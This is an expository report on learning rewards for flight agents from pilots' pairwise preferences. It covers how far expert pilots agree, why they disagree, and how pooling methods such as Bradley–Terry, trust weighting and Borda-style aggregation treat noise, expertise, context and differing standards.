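In the reaching task, the learned reward favoured spinning fast because it gave weight to one of the arm's angular velocities. When Tien and colleagues removed the features irrelevant to the true reward, performance improved greatly. A drone reward that includes angular velocities the judge can't see could have the same problem. Tien and colleagues also found that errors in the preferences and missing information about the true causes can make the confusion worse, so an inattentive judge and a poor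 feature list would add to the problem.

Engineers therefore have to include everything pilots care about and as little else as possible. Pruning reward trees can also help, because it limits the size of the model. Collecting comparisons while the agent learns should help too, since any instructor would reject a flight past the runway. But it wouldn't correct a fault the instructor doesn't notice, such as low speed.

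An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a video game in which agents must collect a coin that is always on the right, so they can learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. An agent that practised landing only in a headwind might similarly learn habits that fail in a crosswind.

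### Can questioning change the preference itself?

All these remedies assume that instructors already have a standard to record, but instructors may develop part of that standard while answering. Most have never had to decide how firm a touchdown must be to cancel out an early correction, and they may form a settled view while making 200 comparisons.

The delivery-game experiments show that the way researchers ask can change people's answers. People who saw the return or regret on the screen were not told to use it, but their choices still moved towards it. Adding a g-meter to make up for missing sensations could likewise lead pilots to give g-force more weight than they would in the air. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Similarly,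 a pilot might be stricter when setting an example for students than when judging a colleague.

None of this proves that the underlying standard changed. Participants in the delivery game learned the point values beforehand, and the researchers tried to change only how people turned those values into choices. Pilots have no point values, so their standards might be easier to shift, but their years of flying should make those standards more stable.

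Order effects are fairly easy to measure. If pilots choose landing A 75% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.10 and 0.20. In Xing's formula, A's real advantage contributes the average of these, 0.65, and coming first adds 0.45. Researchers can estimate this effect and remove it by showing each pair equally often in both orders.

Researchers could test whether questioning shapes the standard by randomly dividing similar pilots into two groups. One group would start with pairs of flights that differ mainly in smoothness, and the other with pairs that differ mainly in speed of response. Both groups would then judge the same new flights, immediately and again some weeks later. If the comparisons only reveal an existing standard, the groups should agree on the new flights, apart from chance differences. If they disagree at first but not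 later, the early pairs had a temporary effect on attention. A lasting difference would mean the choice of pairs had changed the pilots' standard. This test would be especially useful when a program chooses the pairs, because its early choices could influence the judgement it is meant to learn.

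## How far do expert pilots agree?

Even if each pilot has a settled standard, those standards may differ. Researchers have studied agreement between pilots in two settings. In one, test pilots fly the same aircraft and rate its handling qualities. In the other, instructors and examiners assess the same crew, often on video. The figures from the two settings aren't interchangeable, because the test pilots are rating an aircraft rather than somebody's flying.

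*Inter-rater agreement* is how closely different judges agree about the same case. *Intra-rater agreement* is how closely one judge agrees with their own earlier verdict on it.

### Test pilots rating aircraft

Taylor and Iliff (1969), in *Fixed-Base Simulator Pilot Rating Surveys for Predicting Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities*, had 18 pilots rate the same 19 simulated aircraft. The basic NASA simulator had a stick, a few instruments and a picture of the view outside, and it didn't move. The pilots rolled from a 45-degree bank on one side to 45 degrees on the other, turned through 90 degrees and held the wings level. They could also add their own manoeuvres. They used a forerunner of the Cooper–Harper scale, which already divided aircraft into satisfactory (1 to 3), acceptable but unsatisfactory (4 to 6) and unacceptable (7 to 9).

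The typical pilot's ratings differed from the pilots' average with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Individual pilots' standard deviations ranged from 0.78 to 2.69. Those of six engineers, not all of whom had flown, ranged from 1.02 to 1.79, so on this simple task the engineers were about as close to the pilots' average as the pilots were.

Pilots agreed most about good aircraft. The standard deviation of their ratings was about 1.0 at the good end of the scale and 2.0 in the middle. Part of this difference comes from the scale, since nobody can rate an excellent aircraft better than 1.

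Engineers now call the three bands of the Cooper–Harper scale Level 1, Level 2 and Level 3. Ratings that differ by one or two points will often fall in different levels. The table shows estimates of how often one pilot's rating would fall outside Level 2, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve around the group's average and that pilots round to the nearest whole number.

| Standard deviation | Aircraft with an average rating of 4 | Aircraft with an average rating of 5 |
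|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% | 6% |
| 1.3 | 38% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 51% | 45% |

With a standard deviation of 2.0, two pilots would put an aircraft with an average rating of 5 in different levels about 60% of the time. This estimate assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, which is reasonable. Taylor and Iliff compared a bell curve with that standard deviation, cut off at 1 and 10, with their pilots' ratings and found a good match, except that the curve predicted too many very good ratings.

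Pilots' ratings did cross a boundary for the aircraft that rolled too abruptly, which some rated 4 and others 7. Bailey and colleagues report that a US military handbook sets an aircraft's level by its median rating, which must be no worse than 3.5 for Level 1 and 6.5 for Level 2. With three pilots, one pilot's opinion would decide the abrupt aircraft's level, because ratings of 4, 4 and 7 would put it in Level 2 and ratings of 4, 7 and 7 would put it in Level 3.

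Newer figures are smaller. Scroggs, Dronfield and Smith (2023), in *Inter- and Intra- Pilot Rating Variability during Dynamic Interface Simulations*, compared ratings from many simulated helicopter landings on ships and found that most standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.8. They still consider this fairly high, because pilots very rarely give a 1 or anything above 6, which leaves only five ratings in regular use. They recommend repeating each test condition enough times to be confident of the result.

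The smaller spread doesn't show that pilots have become more consistent since 1969. These pilots all flew one helicopter model, while the earlier group judged 19 very different aircraft. The wind also varied slightly between many of the landings, so some of the spread may reflect real differences in difficulty.

Agreement also depends on what pilots rate. Adelman and Donnell (1988), in *An empirical study comparing pilots' interrater reliability ratings for workload and effectiveness*, report that pilots agreed considerably more about workload than about an aircraft's technical effectiveness, and that this held for more than one aircraft. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use recorded flights, because recordings don't show workload.

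Collecting more ratings makes the average more reliable. In *The Statistical Treatment of Pilot Opinions on Flying Qualities*, Gedeon surveyed many experienced pilots and found that the distribution of their ratings became more regular as the number of ratings grew. An engineer can then calculate 90% confidence limits for the average. With a standard deviation of 2.0, a standard calculation puts the limits about 1.6 points either side of the average for four pilots and 0.8 for 16.

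But pilots can be divided even when their average rating is precise, and using more pilots may mean less time with each. Bailey and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Kidd and Bull in which a few pilots with longer evaluations produced the same central rating as a larger group with shorter ones, and gave more useful comments.

### What an agreement coefficient measures

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. This can look impressive when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two examiners each pass 90 of the same 100 flights. They both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree about the remaining 10, so they agree on 90%. But if each had handed out 90 passes at random, they would have agreed on about 82% anyway (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

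kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

A *correlation* measures whether two judges' ratings rise and fall together. It can be perfect even if the judges never give the same rating. *Assessment of IE Reliability*, which describes a grading session for airline instructors and evaluators, has a four-point overall scale: 1 is unsatisfactory, 2 acceptable, 3 standard and 4 above average. Two imaginary instructors might use it like this:

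| Landing | Instructor A | Instructor B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2 |
| Fifth | 2 | 1 |

B always gives one point less than A, so the correlation between their marks is 1, yet B fails two landings that A passes. An *intraclass correlation* for absolute agreement treats a constant difference in severity as disagreement, and for these marks it is only 0.58. A published reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient the researchers used.

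If these instructors compared the landings in pairs, they would prefer the same landing whenever their marks for the two differed. A constant difference in severity doesn't affect a comparison, which is an advantage of asking for preferences.

### Instructors and examiners rating crews

Much of the research on instructors' ratings concerns *non-technical skills*, such as communication, teamwork and decision-making. Gontar and Hoermann (2015) found that reliability ranged from poor to excellent, depending on the skill. Raters were more consistent with one another about social skills than cognitive ones, and more consistent under high workload than low.

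A plausible explanation is that raters agree more about what they can observe. They can hear a captain ask the first officer for an opinion, but they have to infer whether the captain has noticed a developing problem. A demanding flight also gives the crew more chances to show their skills. If the same is true of handling, pilots should agree more about a gusty approach than about a calm one.

Test–retest reliability, which measures how closely repeated ratings match, averaged .6. Agreement between pilots' self-ratings and their instructors' ratings averaged .5, based on only 12 pilots.

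Much of the apparent disagreement between pilots and instructors, whose ratings correlate at .5, may come from inconsistency in each person's own ratings. If one person's ratings correlate at only .6 from one occasion to the next, the ratings of two people with identical standards should also correlate at only about .6. The usual correction for unreliable ratings would divide .5 by .6, giving .83, assuming that the pilots' and the instructors' ratings are equally inconsistent.

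Mavin, Roth and Dekker (2013), in *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, asked 92 airline pilots to rate videos of crews in a simulator. Each pilot saw a poor, an average and a good performance and rated each on six criteria, using five-point scales. The ratings varied considerably between flight examiners, captains and first officers, even though everyone used the same form. A research team that recruited only examiners might therefore learn a different standard from one that recruited first officers.

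*Reliability of CRM Evaluations*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, summarises three years of research at a regional and a major airline. In that research, some ratings of crew resource management (CRM), the industry's name for how a crew works together, were as reliable as ratings of technical performance.

### Why pilots disagree

Test pilots who disagree about an aircraft may have flown it differently. In the sidestep landing, a pilot who moves sharply to the centreline can expose a fault that a gentler pilot never encounters. To get consistent ratings, Bailey and colleagues recommend telling pilots how quickly to manoeuvre. To find hidden faults, they want pilots to try different techniques, and they accept the extra variation in ratings.

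One way to limit such differences is to let pilots practise first. Hoefinger, Blanken and Strecker's *Evaluation of ADS-33E Cargo Helicopter Requirements Using a CH-53G* describes flight tests in which five test pilots rated a heavy transport helicopter on 13 tasks. Each pilot repeated a manoeuvre until they could fly it consistently, then made three runs for the rating. The team also suggests letting pilots try a hovering turn from either seat, because the visual cues look different from each.

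Pilots who watch a recording all see the same flight, so differences in their own flying technique can't cause them to disagree. The spread among test pilots may therefore overstate how much pilots would disagree about recordings. But pilots watching a screen have less information than pilots in flight, which could make them disagree more.

People can also agree about what happened and still give different ratings, as they did with the abrupt aircraft. *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?* found the same pattern in ratings of crews. Three pairs of airline captains watched two video scenarios, and some reached different assessments for the same or similar reasons.

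Some of the disagreement comes from how pilots use the scale. According to Bailey and colleagues, some test pilots look for the description that fits best, while others work through the yes-or-no questions in order, which gives more consistent ratings. In 1989, Wilson and Riley tried to enforce the second approach with a computer program that showed only the part of the scale that a pilot's answers had led to. Experienced pilots didn't necessarily like it, because they wanted to weigh the wording of the whole scale.

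Pilots may also have different tasks in mind. Some rate only what happened in the simulator, while others try to predict how the real aircraft would behave. Cooper and Harper thought explicitly describing the mission was probably the most important way to make ratings objective.

Taylor and Iliff tested a mild version of this. Some of their pilots gave each aircraft a general rating and also rated it for five specific missions, such as an operational fighter, a supersonic airliner, or a light aircraft for a civilian with little experience. Naming the mission didn't noticeably reduce the spread. But the descriptions were only a sentence or two long, and the pilots still chose their own manoeuvres. Cooper and Harper meant a much fuller definition, including what the pilot must accomplish and under what conditions.

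The other aircraft a pilot has flown also influence their ratings, a bias that Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight* describes as unconscious. Someone used to a nimble fighter may find a sluggish response unacceptable when a transport pilot would barely notice it. Bailey and colleagues think it is especially important for pilots who know only one or two types of aircraft to fly good, bad and middling examples before they start rating.

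Finally, judges may base their ratings on different parts of the same event. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2014), in *Good reasons for high variability (low inter-rater reliability) in performance assessment*, had nine pairs of pilots assess a captain who made a decision involving risk. The ratings varied considerably, but the pilots had good reasons for them. A fuzzy-logic model, which treats a category such as "good" as a matter of degree, predicted the ratings fairly closely. The researchers argue that airlines could use such differences in training to make crews more resilient, instead of only trying to remove them.

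This suggests that not all disagreement is error, but it is not conclusive. Nine pairs judging one captain is a small sample, and people can give sensible reasons that didn't lead to their verdict, as the shoppers did with the stockings.

### Inconsistency or a lasting difference?

Taylor and Iliff attributed variation in ratings both to the pilot's experience and interpretation of the scale and to apparently random fluctuation in the pilot's judgement. A single rating from each pilot can't separate these two sources, because a pilot who rates an aircraft two points worse than everyone else may hold a stricter standard or may have judged more harshly than usual that day.

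Repeated ratings can separate them. If a pilot rates the same aircraft several times without recognising it, the spread of those ratings measures the pilot's inconsistency. Variances, which are the squares of standard deviations, add up:

total variance = variance from lasting differences between pilots + variance within one pilot

Suppose the total standard deviation for one aircraft is 1.3, which gives a variance of 1.69. The share that comes from lasting differences depends on how steady the pilots are:

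| Standard deviation of one pilot's repeated ratings | Standard deviation from lasting differences | Lasting differences as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 15% |

In the top row, each pilot rates consistently, but the pilots disagree with one another. The pilots in the bottom row mostly share a standard but apply it inconsistently, so averaging several ratings from each pilot would bring their scores much closer together.

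Repeating the ratings for several aircraft would also show whether a lasting difference between pilots is one of severity or taste. A severe pilot rates every aircraft about a point worse than other pilots do. A pilot with different tastes might rate a twitchy aircraft better than other pilots do and a sluggish one worse. Only a difference in taste changes which aircraft the pilot prefers.

In the 1969 survey, the same pilot was furthest from the average for four of the six missions. This suggests a lasting trait of the pilot, which could be an unusual standard or unusually erratic ratings.

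Bailey and colleagues recommend repeating 10% to 20% of the evaluations without telling the pilots which ones. They note that engineers often repeat the most interesting aircraft. Those may be the ones that pilots found hardest to rate, so repeating them could exaggerate the pilots' inconsistency. Choosing the repeats at random would avoid this. A pilot who remembers a flight may repeat the earlier rating from memory, which would understate the inconsistency.

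### Can training bring raters together?

Training for raters usually covers what to look for, what each criterion means, and what each grade looks like in practice. A workshop for flight instructors at Purdue University covered all three. *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation* describes an experiment on the workshop with 29 instructors, who graded student pilots in scripted simulator videos. The experiment included tests before and after the workshop and a control group, which matters because people may grade more consistently the second time simply from practice.

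O'Connor, Hoermann and colleagues describe an earlier European trial of NOTECHS, a system for rating non-technical skills. After a short training session, 105 instructors from 14 airlines rated captains and first officers in eight filmed scenarios. Such a trial can measure how closely instructors agree after training, but it can't measure how much the training helped without ratings from before the session.

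Test pilots get simpler training. Before the ratings began, Taylor and Iliff gave each pilot one aircraft that was easy to control and two that were very difficult, and they report that this helped stabilise the ratings. Bailey and colleagues want the same engineers to brief every pilot, so that everyone hears the same explanation of the scale.

The Purdue study's title distinguishes two goals: agreement among instructors (inter-rater) and agreement between instructors and a reference grade (*referent-rater*). Instructors could all agree and still be too lenient. A reference grade can correct that, but somebody has to set it. This is easy for a scripted mistake, such as exceeding a speed limit. For smoothness, the reference would be the opinion of whichever experts set it, and training would teach everyone else to reproduce that opinion.

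### Agreement about which flight is better

The main studies of learned flight rewards don't show how often pilots agree when they choose between two flights, because none had more than one human judge. Merk and colleagues leave agreement between several judges to future work. In their study, one person agreed with a hand-written formula 60.7% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of only 0.21.

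Pilots' ratings of aircraft allow a rough guess at how often their preferences might agree. Suppose each pilot's rating differs from the group's average with a standard deviation of 1.3, independently for every aircraft, and each pilot prefers the aircraft they rated better. Two pilots would then choose the same aircraft 59% of the time if the aircraft's average ratings were one point apart, 76% if two points apart and 90% if three points apart. These figures are probably too low. Part of the 1.3 may come from some pilots rating every aircraft more harshly than others do, which doesn't affect comparisons, and part may come from differences in how the pilots fly. Preferences between flights also may not behave like ratings of aircraft.

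To measure agreement directly, researchers would need several pilots to judge the same pairs of recordings, and to judge some of them twice. A pilot who makes mistakes on 10% of pairs would give the same answer both times on 82% of the repeated pairs, and two such pilots with identical views would also agree 82% of the time. If they agreed only 70% of the time, their settled views would have to differ on about 19% of the pairs. Without the repeats, researchers couldn't tell real disagreement from mistakes.

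The result would also depend heavily on which pairs the researchers chose. If two pilots with the same standard each have a 95% chance of picking the better flight, they will agree about 90% of the time. On a close pair, where each has a 60% chance, they will agree only 52% of the time. Researchers would have to report agreement separately for easy and close pairs, because almost any group of pilots would show high agreement on a set that mostly paired crashes with good landings.

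## What does disagreement imply about the value being learned?

When pilots disagree about which of two flights is better, a program that learns from their answers has to treat the disagreement somehow. The right treatment depends on its cause, and there are four plausible ones:

| Explanation | Why pilots give different answers | What should bring their answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | They share one standard but apply it inconsistently | Averaging each pilot's answers to the same question |
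| Unequal expertise | Some notice or understand things that others miss | Pointing out what the others missed |
| Unstated context | They have different situations in mind, such as different missions | Telling everyone the mission |
| Several standards | They want different things from a flight, and none of them is mistaken | None of these |

Bewley and colleagues lean towards the last explanation. Their central thesis is that no unambiguous model of good handling exists. They also say that comparisons have the advantage of letting researchers combine several experts' answers without first agreeing on a common scoring system. That works when pilots differ in how harshly they score, but if they have different tastes, combining their answers hides the disagreement without resolving it.

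### Why pooled answers can't show the cause

Suppose 60 out of 100 pilots always prefer the gentle flight in the jet chase, and the other 40 always prefer the quick one. If each pilot answers once, the total is 60 to 40. Now suppose instead that each of the 100 pilots chooses the gentle flight 60% of the time. The total is again about 60 to 40. Asking more pilots once each wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Neither would measuring how often pilots agree, because two pilots picked at random would give the same answer about 52% of the time in both cases.

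A program that fits the Bradley–Terry model to these totals learns the same reward from both groups. With a temperature of 10 and the hand-written chase formula, it would set the weight on roll to about 8, which gives the gentle flight a 60% chance of being chosen. That weight describes every pilot in the undecided group reasonably well, but nobody in the divided group. If the divided pilots judged by this formula, 40 of them would have a weight below 7.5, where the quick flight scores higher, and the other 60 would have a weight well above 7.5.

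Asking each pilot the same question twice separates the two cases:

| Answers | Two settled groups | 100 undecided pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle flight both times | 60 | 36 |
| Quick flight both times | 40 | 16 |
| One of each | 0 | 48 |

This works only if researchers record who gave each answer. Even then, it only distinguishes noise from the other three explanations, because a pilot who lacks expertise, imagines a different mission or holds a different standard may give the same answer every time.

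Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the reward model. They show that the term covers careless answers, differences between judges and unstated objectives. A single pooled reward has to combine all of these, even if the researchers haven't thought about how.

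### If the disagreement is noise

Much of the disagreement may well be noise, because instructors' ratings match their own earlier ratings only moderately well. If noise is the main cause, pooling is the right method because it averages out the errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled comparisons rank items by their average value if the random variation is independent and follows the same pattern for every item. Researchers could then ask many pilots a few questions each without needing to know who answered what.

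If some flights divide opinion more than others, the learned reward may not rank them by their average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated this with items whose basic values ranged from 0 to 1. Items below 0.8 always kept their basic value, while items above 0.8 were worth either double or nothing, with equal chances. An item at 0.9 is still worth 0.9 on average, but it wins only half of its comparisons, while an item at 0.7 wins about 80%. The learned scores followed the win rates, not the average values. A bold recovery that a pilot judges brilliant one day and reckless another could likewise score below a merely competent one.

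### If some pilots know more than others

An instructor who notices a dangerously low airspeed is a better judge of that landing than one who doesn't, and few people would want a reward function to average their judgements. To test whether expertise explains a disagreement, researchers could replay the part of the flight where the speed drops and ask both instructors again. If only the one who missed it changes their answer, the disagreement came from what they had noticed.

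Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that the same judge may also be reliable on some parts of a task and unreliable on others. A navy pilot, for example, might be an excellent judge of steep approaches but an ordinary judge of aerobatics. Daniels-Koch and Freedman extended a standard benchmark to include this kind of variation and showed that existing methods, which assume that all answers are equally reliable, handle it poorly. Their own methods used levels of expertise specified in advance, which is easier than estimating expertise from the answers.

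Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate it by giving each expert a trust value, α, within the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(R_A − R_B)))

R_A and R_B are the returns of the two flights under the reward being learned. An expert with a high α usually chooses the flight with the higher return, and one with an α of zero chooses at random. An expert with a negative α usually chooses the flight with the lower return, so the program can still learn from their answers by reversing them.

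The program has to learn the reward and the trust values together:

1. It starts by giving every flight a return of zero and every expert the same trust.
2. It adjusts the reward to fit a batch of answers. Because all the experts count equally at first, the larger camp sets the direction.
3. It raises the trust of experts whose answers fit the reward and lowers the trust of those whose answers don't.
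4. It rescales the trust values so that the largest is 1 or −1, and repeats the adjustments with trusted experts counting for more.

The starting point matters because the formula has two equally good solutions. If the program reverses the sign of the reward and of every trust value, all its predictions stay the same. The answers alone therefore can't show whether three experts are right and a fourth is wrong, or the other way round. Hosseini and colleagues rely on most of the experts being right, and tested what happens when they aren't, with 200 runs for each group:

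| Simulated experts | Runs that learned the right reward |
|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 answering at random | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 consistently wrong | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 consistently wrong | 0% |

When the program started from a large random reward instead of zero, the first two figures fell to 18% and 36%. The researchers also tried every mixture of ten experts. Starting from zero, the program found the right reward about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered consistently wrong ones, and it learned the opposite reward when the wrong experts outnumbered the reliable ones.

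The method also produced better agents. In one task, a simulated robot arm learned to sweep an object into place from the answers of three reliable experts and one who was consistently wrong. It succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when it had the true reward. A method that trusted all four experts equally almost never succeeded. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, an expert who was always wrong was more useful than one who answered at random, because the program could reverse the wrong answers.

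### When does this silence a competent minority?

All the experts in those experiments were programs, and the "wrong" ones answered as if the worst behaviour were the best. Hardly any pilot judges flights that way. A negative trust value might mean that someone had misread the question or mixed up the buttons, and reversing those answers would be sensible. But disagreement is much more likely to come from a pilot with a different idea of good flying, and the method can handle that pilot's answers badly.

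Two pilots can each match the majority's reward on 70% of pairs for different reasons. The first shares the majority's standard but makes mistakes on 30% of pairs. The second never makes a mistake but belongs to a minority that prefers gentler flying, which changes the answer on 30% of pairs. If the returns in every pair differ by the same amount, the basic formula gives both pilots the same trust, less than a third of what it gives a pilot who matches the reward 95% of the time. Asked the same question twice, the first pilot would give the same answer only 58% of the time, while the second always would. Repeated questions would therefore distinguish the two pilots, though Hosseini and colleagues present it as a strength that their method doesn't need them.

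The choice of pairs can make this problem worse. If a program mostly selects pairs of flights on which its models' predictions differ, many pairs may contrast quick flying with gentle flying. The minority pilot might then match the majority on only 30% of the pairs and receive negative trust. The program would reverse all of that pilot's answers, including those on which everyone agreed. If the pilot had rejected a flight that nearly stalled, the program would treat that answer as evidence in favour of nearly stalling.

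A minority can also be right about the facts. One pilot in a group of five may have flown a jet that spins if pulled too hard in a turn, and so may mark down manoeuvres that the other four admire. A reliability estimate based on agreement would give that pilot less weight, even though the disagreement comes from experience the others lack.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest using evidence from outside the comparisons to settle which direction is right. They describe a 2025 method by Pavel Czempin and colleagues that checks its results against a trusted set of answers. For pilots, this set could include recordings with scripted faults, such as a stall warning. Researchers could then reduce a pilot's weight for missing known faults or contradicting their own answers, not merely for disagreeing with colleagues. For smoothness, though, researchers would have to choose whose idea of it to use before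 they could script a correct answer.

### If pilots have different missions in mind

In the chase, a pilot who imagines filming the other jet would want a steady view, while one who imagines a dogfight would want a quick response. They might agree completely if told what the chase was for. Researchers could test this by giving each pilot one mission, collecting answers, and then switching the missions. If the answers change with the mission, the pilots' apparent disagreement came partly from their different assumptions about the chase's purpose.

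The brief mission descriptions in the 1969 survey didn't bring pilots' ratings of aircraft noticeably closer together, but a full mission description might have more effect on judgements of recorded flights.

A program can easily mistake context for values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) grouped people by the travel options they said they would choose. The groups were meant to reflect different values, but they also reflected the purpose of the trip, such as shopping or business. The same person might take a slow bus to go shopping but pay for a fast train to get to a meeting.

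Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a way to detect such mixtures by estimating each item's average score and how widely that score varies with the hidden context. One version amounts to Thurstone's law with uncorrelated scores and a separate spread for each item. The researchers then calculate *r*², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. A value of 1 would mean that hidden context had no effect.

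They tried this on a well-known set of comparisons between chatbot answers. For half the pairs, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers combined the halves without telling the program which was which:

| Comparisons used | *r*² | How often the standard reward preferred a harmful answer to a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 52% |
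| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 4% |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 25% |

The last column comes from prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The drop in *r*² shows that something was missing from the combined data, but not what, because careless answers or a divided group of judges would also lower it. The spread of estimated scores was still useful. When the researchers used a second version of their method and ranked each answer by the lowest 1% of its estimated scores, the preference for harmful answers fell from 25% to 13%, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. A cautious reward for flying could similarly favour flights that no group of pilots strongly dislikes.

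If the mission does explain the disagreement, researchers can address it fairly simply by telling pilots the mission and recording it as a feature. A reward tree could then apply different rules about bank depending on whether the mission is a dogfight, and anyone reading the tree could see why the same turn scored differently in the two cases.

### If several standards are good ones

Pilots may still disagree after they have answered repeatedly, seen everything relevant and been told the same mission. Tight and gentle flying each have advantages, and squadrons pass on different traditions. In that case, there is no single correct weight on roll, so collecting more data won't reveal one.

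Researchers can show that a disagreement lasts and identify what it is about, but no experiment can prove that a standard is legitimate. A stable difference might be a bad habit that one squadron has taught for years, so people responsible for training or safety have to decide which standards are acceptable.

Pooling the answers avoids that decision only in appearance, because it works like an election with a particular voting rule. Suppose A is a quick flight, B is a balanced one and C is very gentle. Sixty percent of pilots rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If researchers compare every pair equally often, the results are:

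| Flight | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average wins | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (quick) | n/a | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B (balanced) | 40% | n/a | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C (very gentle) | 40% | 0% | n/a | 0.4 | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, although 60% of pilots prefer A to B. It even predicts that 58% would choose B over A.

This example illustrates a general result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled preference learning always ranks items by their Borda counts, given unlimited answers and pairs chosen evenly. In a *Borda count*, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Flight A gets two points from 60% of the pilots and none from the rest, an average of 1.2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of links between voting theory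 and machine learning, notes that the Borda count can pass over an option that would beat every other one head to head, which is what happens to Flight A here.

B might be the better model for a mixed group of students, because no pilot ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. But nobody deliberately chose the rule that selects B, and its results can depend on details that seem irrelevant. If researchers leave out C, which no pilot ranks first, A beats B by 60% to 40%. A also wins if researchers keep C but ask about each pair containing it less than half as often as they ask about A and B. A program that avoids asking about poor flights to save the pilots' time could change the winner in this way.

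In an election, the candidates are usually fixed before anyone votes. When an agent learns from comparisons as it flies, the candidates are its own flights. If it flies very gently for a while, it adds more flights like C. Every pilot ranks B above these flights, but only 60% rank A above them. The agent's early flying can therefore affect which style wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can also gain by misrepresenting their views. If slightly more than a third of the pilots who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Pilots have little reason to do this in a small research study, but they might have one if the reward were used to mark their own squadron's trainees.

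Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students, most of them from wealthy families, on paying for college. Information about a grant for poorer students mildly inconveniences the majority but matters a great deal to the rest. Pooled comparisons would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most pilots might slightly prefer a tight turn while a few strongly object because they have seen it end in a stall, yet each objection would count no more than a mild preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They add that giving extra weight to extreme views could also be dangerous, so measuring strength of feeling wouldn't remove the need for judgement.

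### Separating what pilots mean from what they want

Two pilots may agree that one flight was smoother and the other quicker, but disagree about which quality matters more. Or they may mean different things by "smooth". *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of disagreement by first learning a shared meaning for each value, and then how much each person cares about it.

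Their example is a choice between two car routes. The first scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the second scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the routes at −5.6 and −5.4, so they take the second. The driver cares more about efficiency but still chooses the less efficient route because it is much more sustainable. A pilot who cares most about quick responses could prefer a slower flight for a similar reason, so a single choice doesn't show what the pilot values most.

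The program learns what each value means from comparisons on that value alone, such as which of two routes is more sustainable and by how much. It represents each value as a reward function that adds up over the trip. It learns a person's weights by looking for the combination that best explains their behavior. The researchers tested this with simulated firefighters, who had to balance good professional practice against saving lives above all else. The program recovered the weights to within 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of preferences between random attempts.

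The weights were harder to recover for simulated drivers in a model of Shanghai's roads, because the roads that save time often save fuel too. One driver ignored fuel, gave comfort a third of the weight and travel time the rest. The program estimated weights of about 15% for fuel, 40% for comfort and 45% for time, yet predicted 95% of the driver's preferences. If smooth flights are usually accurate too, researchers could have the same trouble working out which quality a pilot cares about. They would need to include flights that are smooth but inaccurate and flights that are accurate but rough.

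For pilots, this approach would mean asking "Which flight was smoother?" and "Which responded faster?" as well as "Which was better flown?" The extra questions would help explain disagreements. If pilots agree about which flight was smoother but not about which was better, they probably weigh smoothness differently. If they disagree about which was smoother, they don't mean the same thing by "smoother", and the method's main assumption fails. Bewley and colleagues expect this problem.

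The method has other limitations. The firefighter test used 10,000 comparisons to learn each value, and each comparison included a precise measure of how much better one attempt was. The method also assumes that a person's overall judgement is a weighted sum of named values, so it can't capture a quality that pilots recognise but have no name for. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the weights may change with the situation. For example, a driver who normally cares about speed may give more weight to sustainability in a crowded neighbourhood.

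### One reward for each group, or for each pilot

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that looks for groups of people with similar weights. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices, adjusts the groups' weights and the shared meanings to fit the choices better, and repeats both steps. It also trains an agent to act on each group's weights. This version needs only people's choices, not statements of how much better one option is.

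In a firefighter test with 15 simulated people who held five different sets of weights, the program usually found four groups, and the groups' rewards matched 97% of their members' preferences. In a driving test with 28 people and 14 sets of weights, it found four to six groups and matched 91%. A few groups can therefore represent a varied population fairly well, at least when it is simulated and follows the program's assumptions. Sometimes two groups with different weights produced agents that behaved identically, so a difference in stated preferences doesn't always change how an agent behaves.

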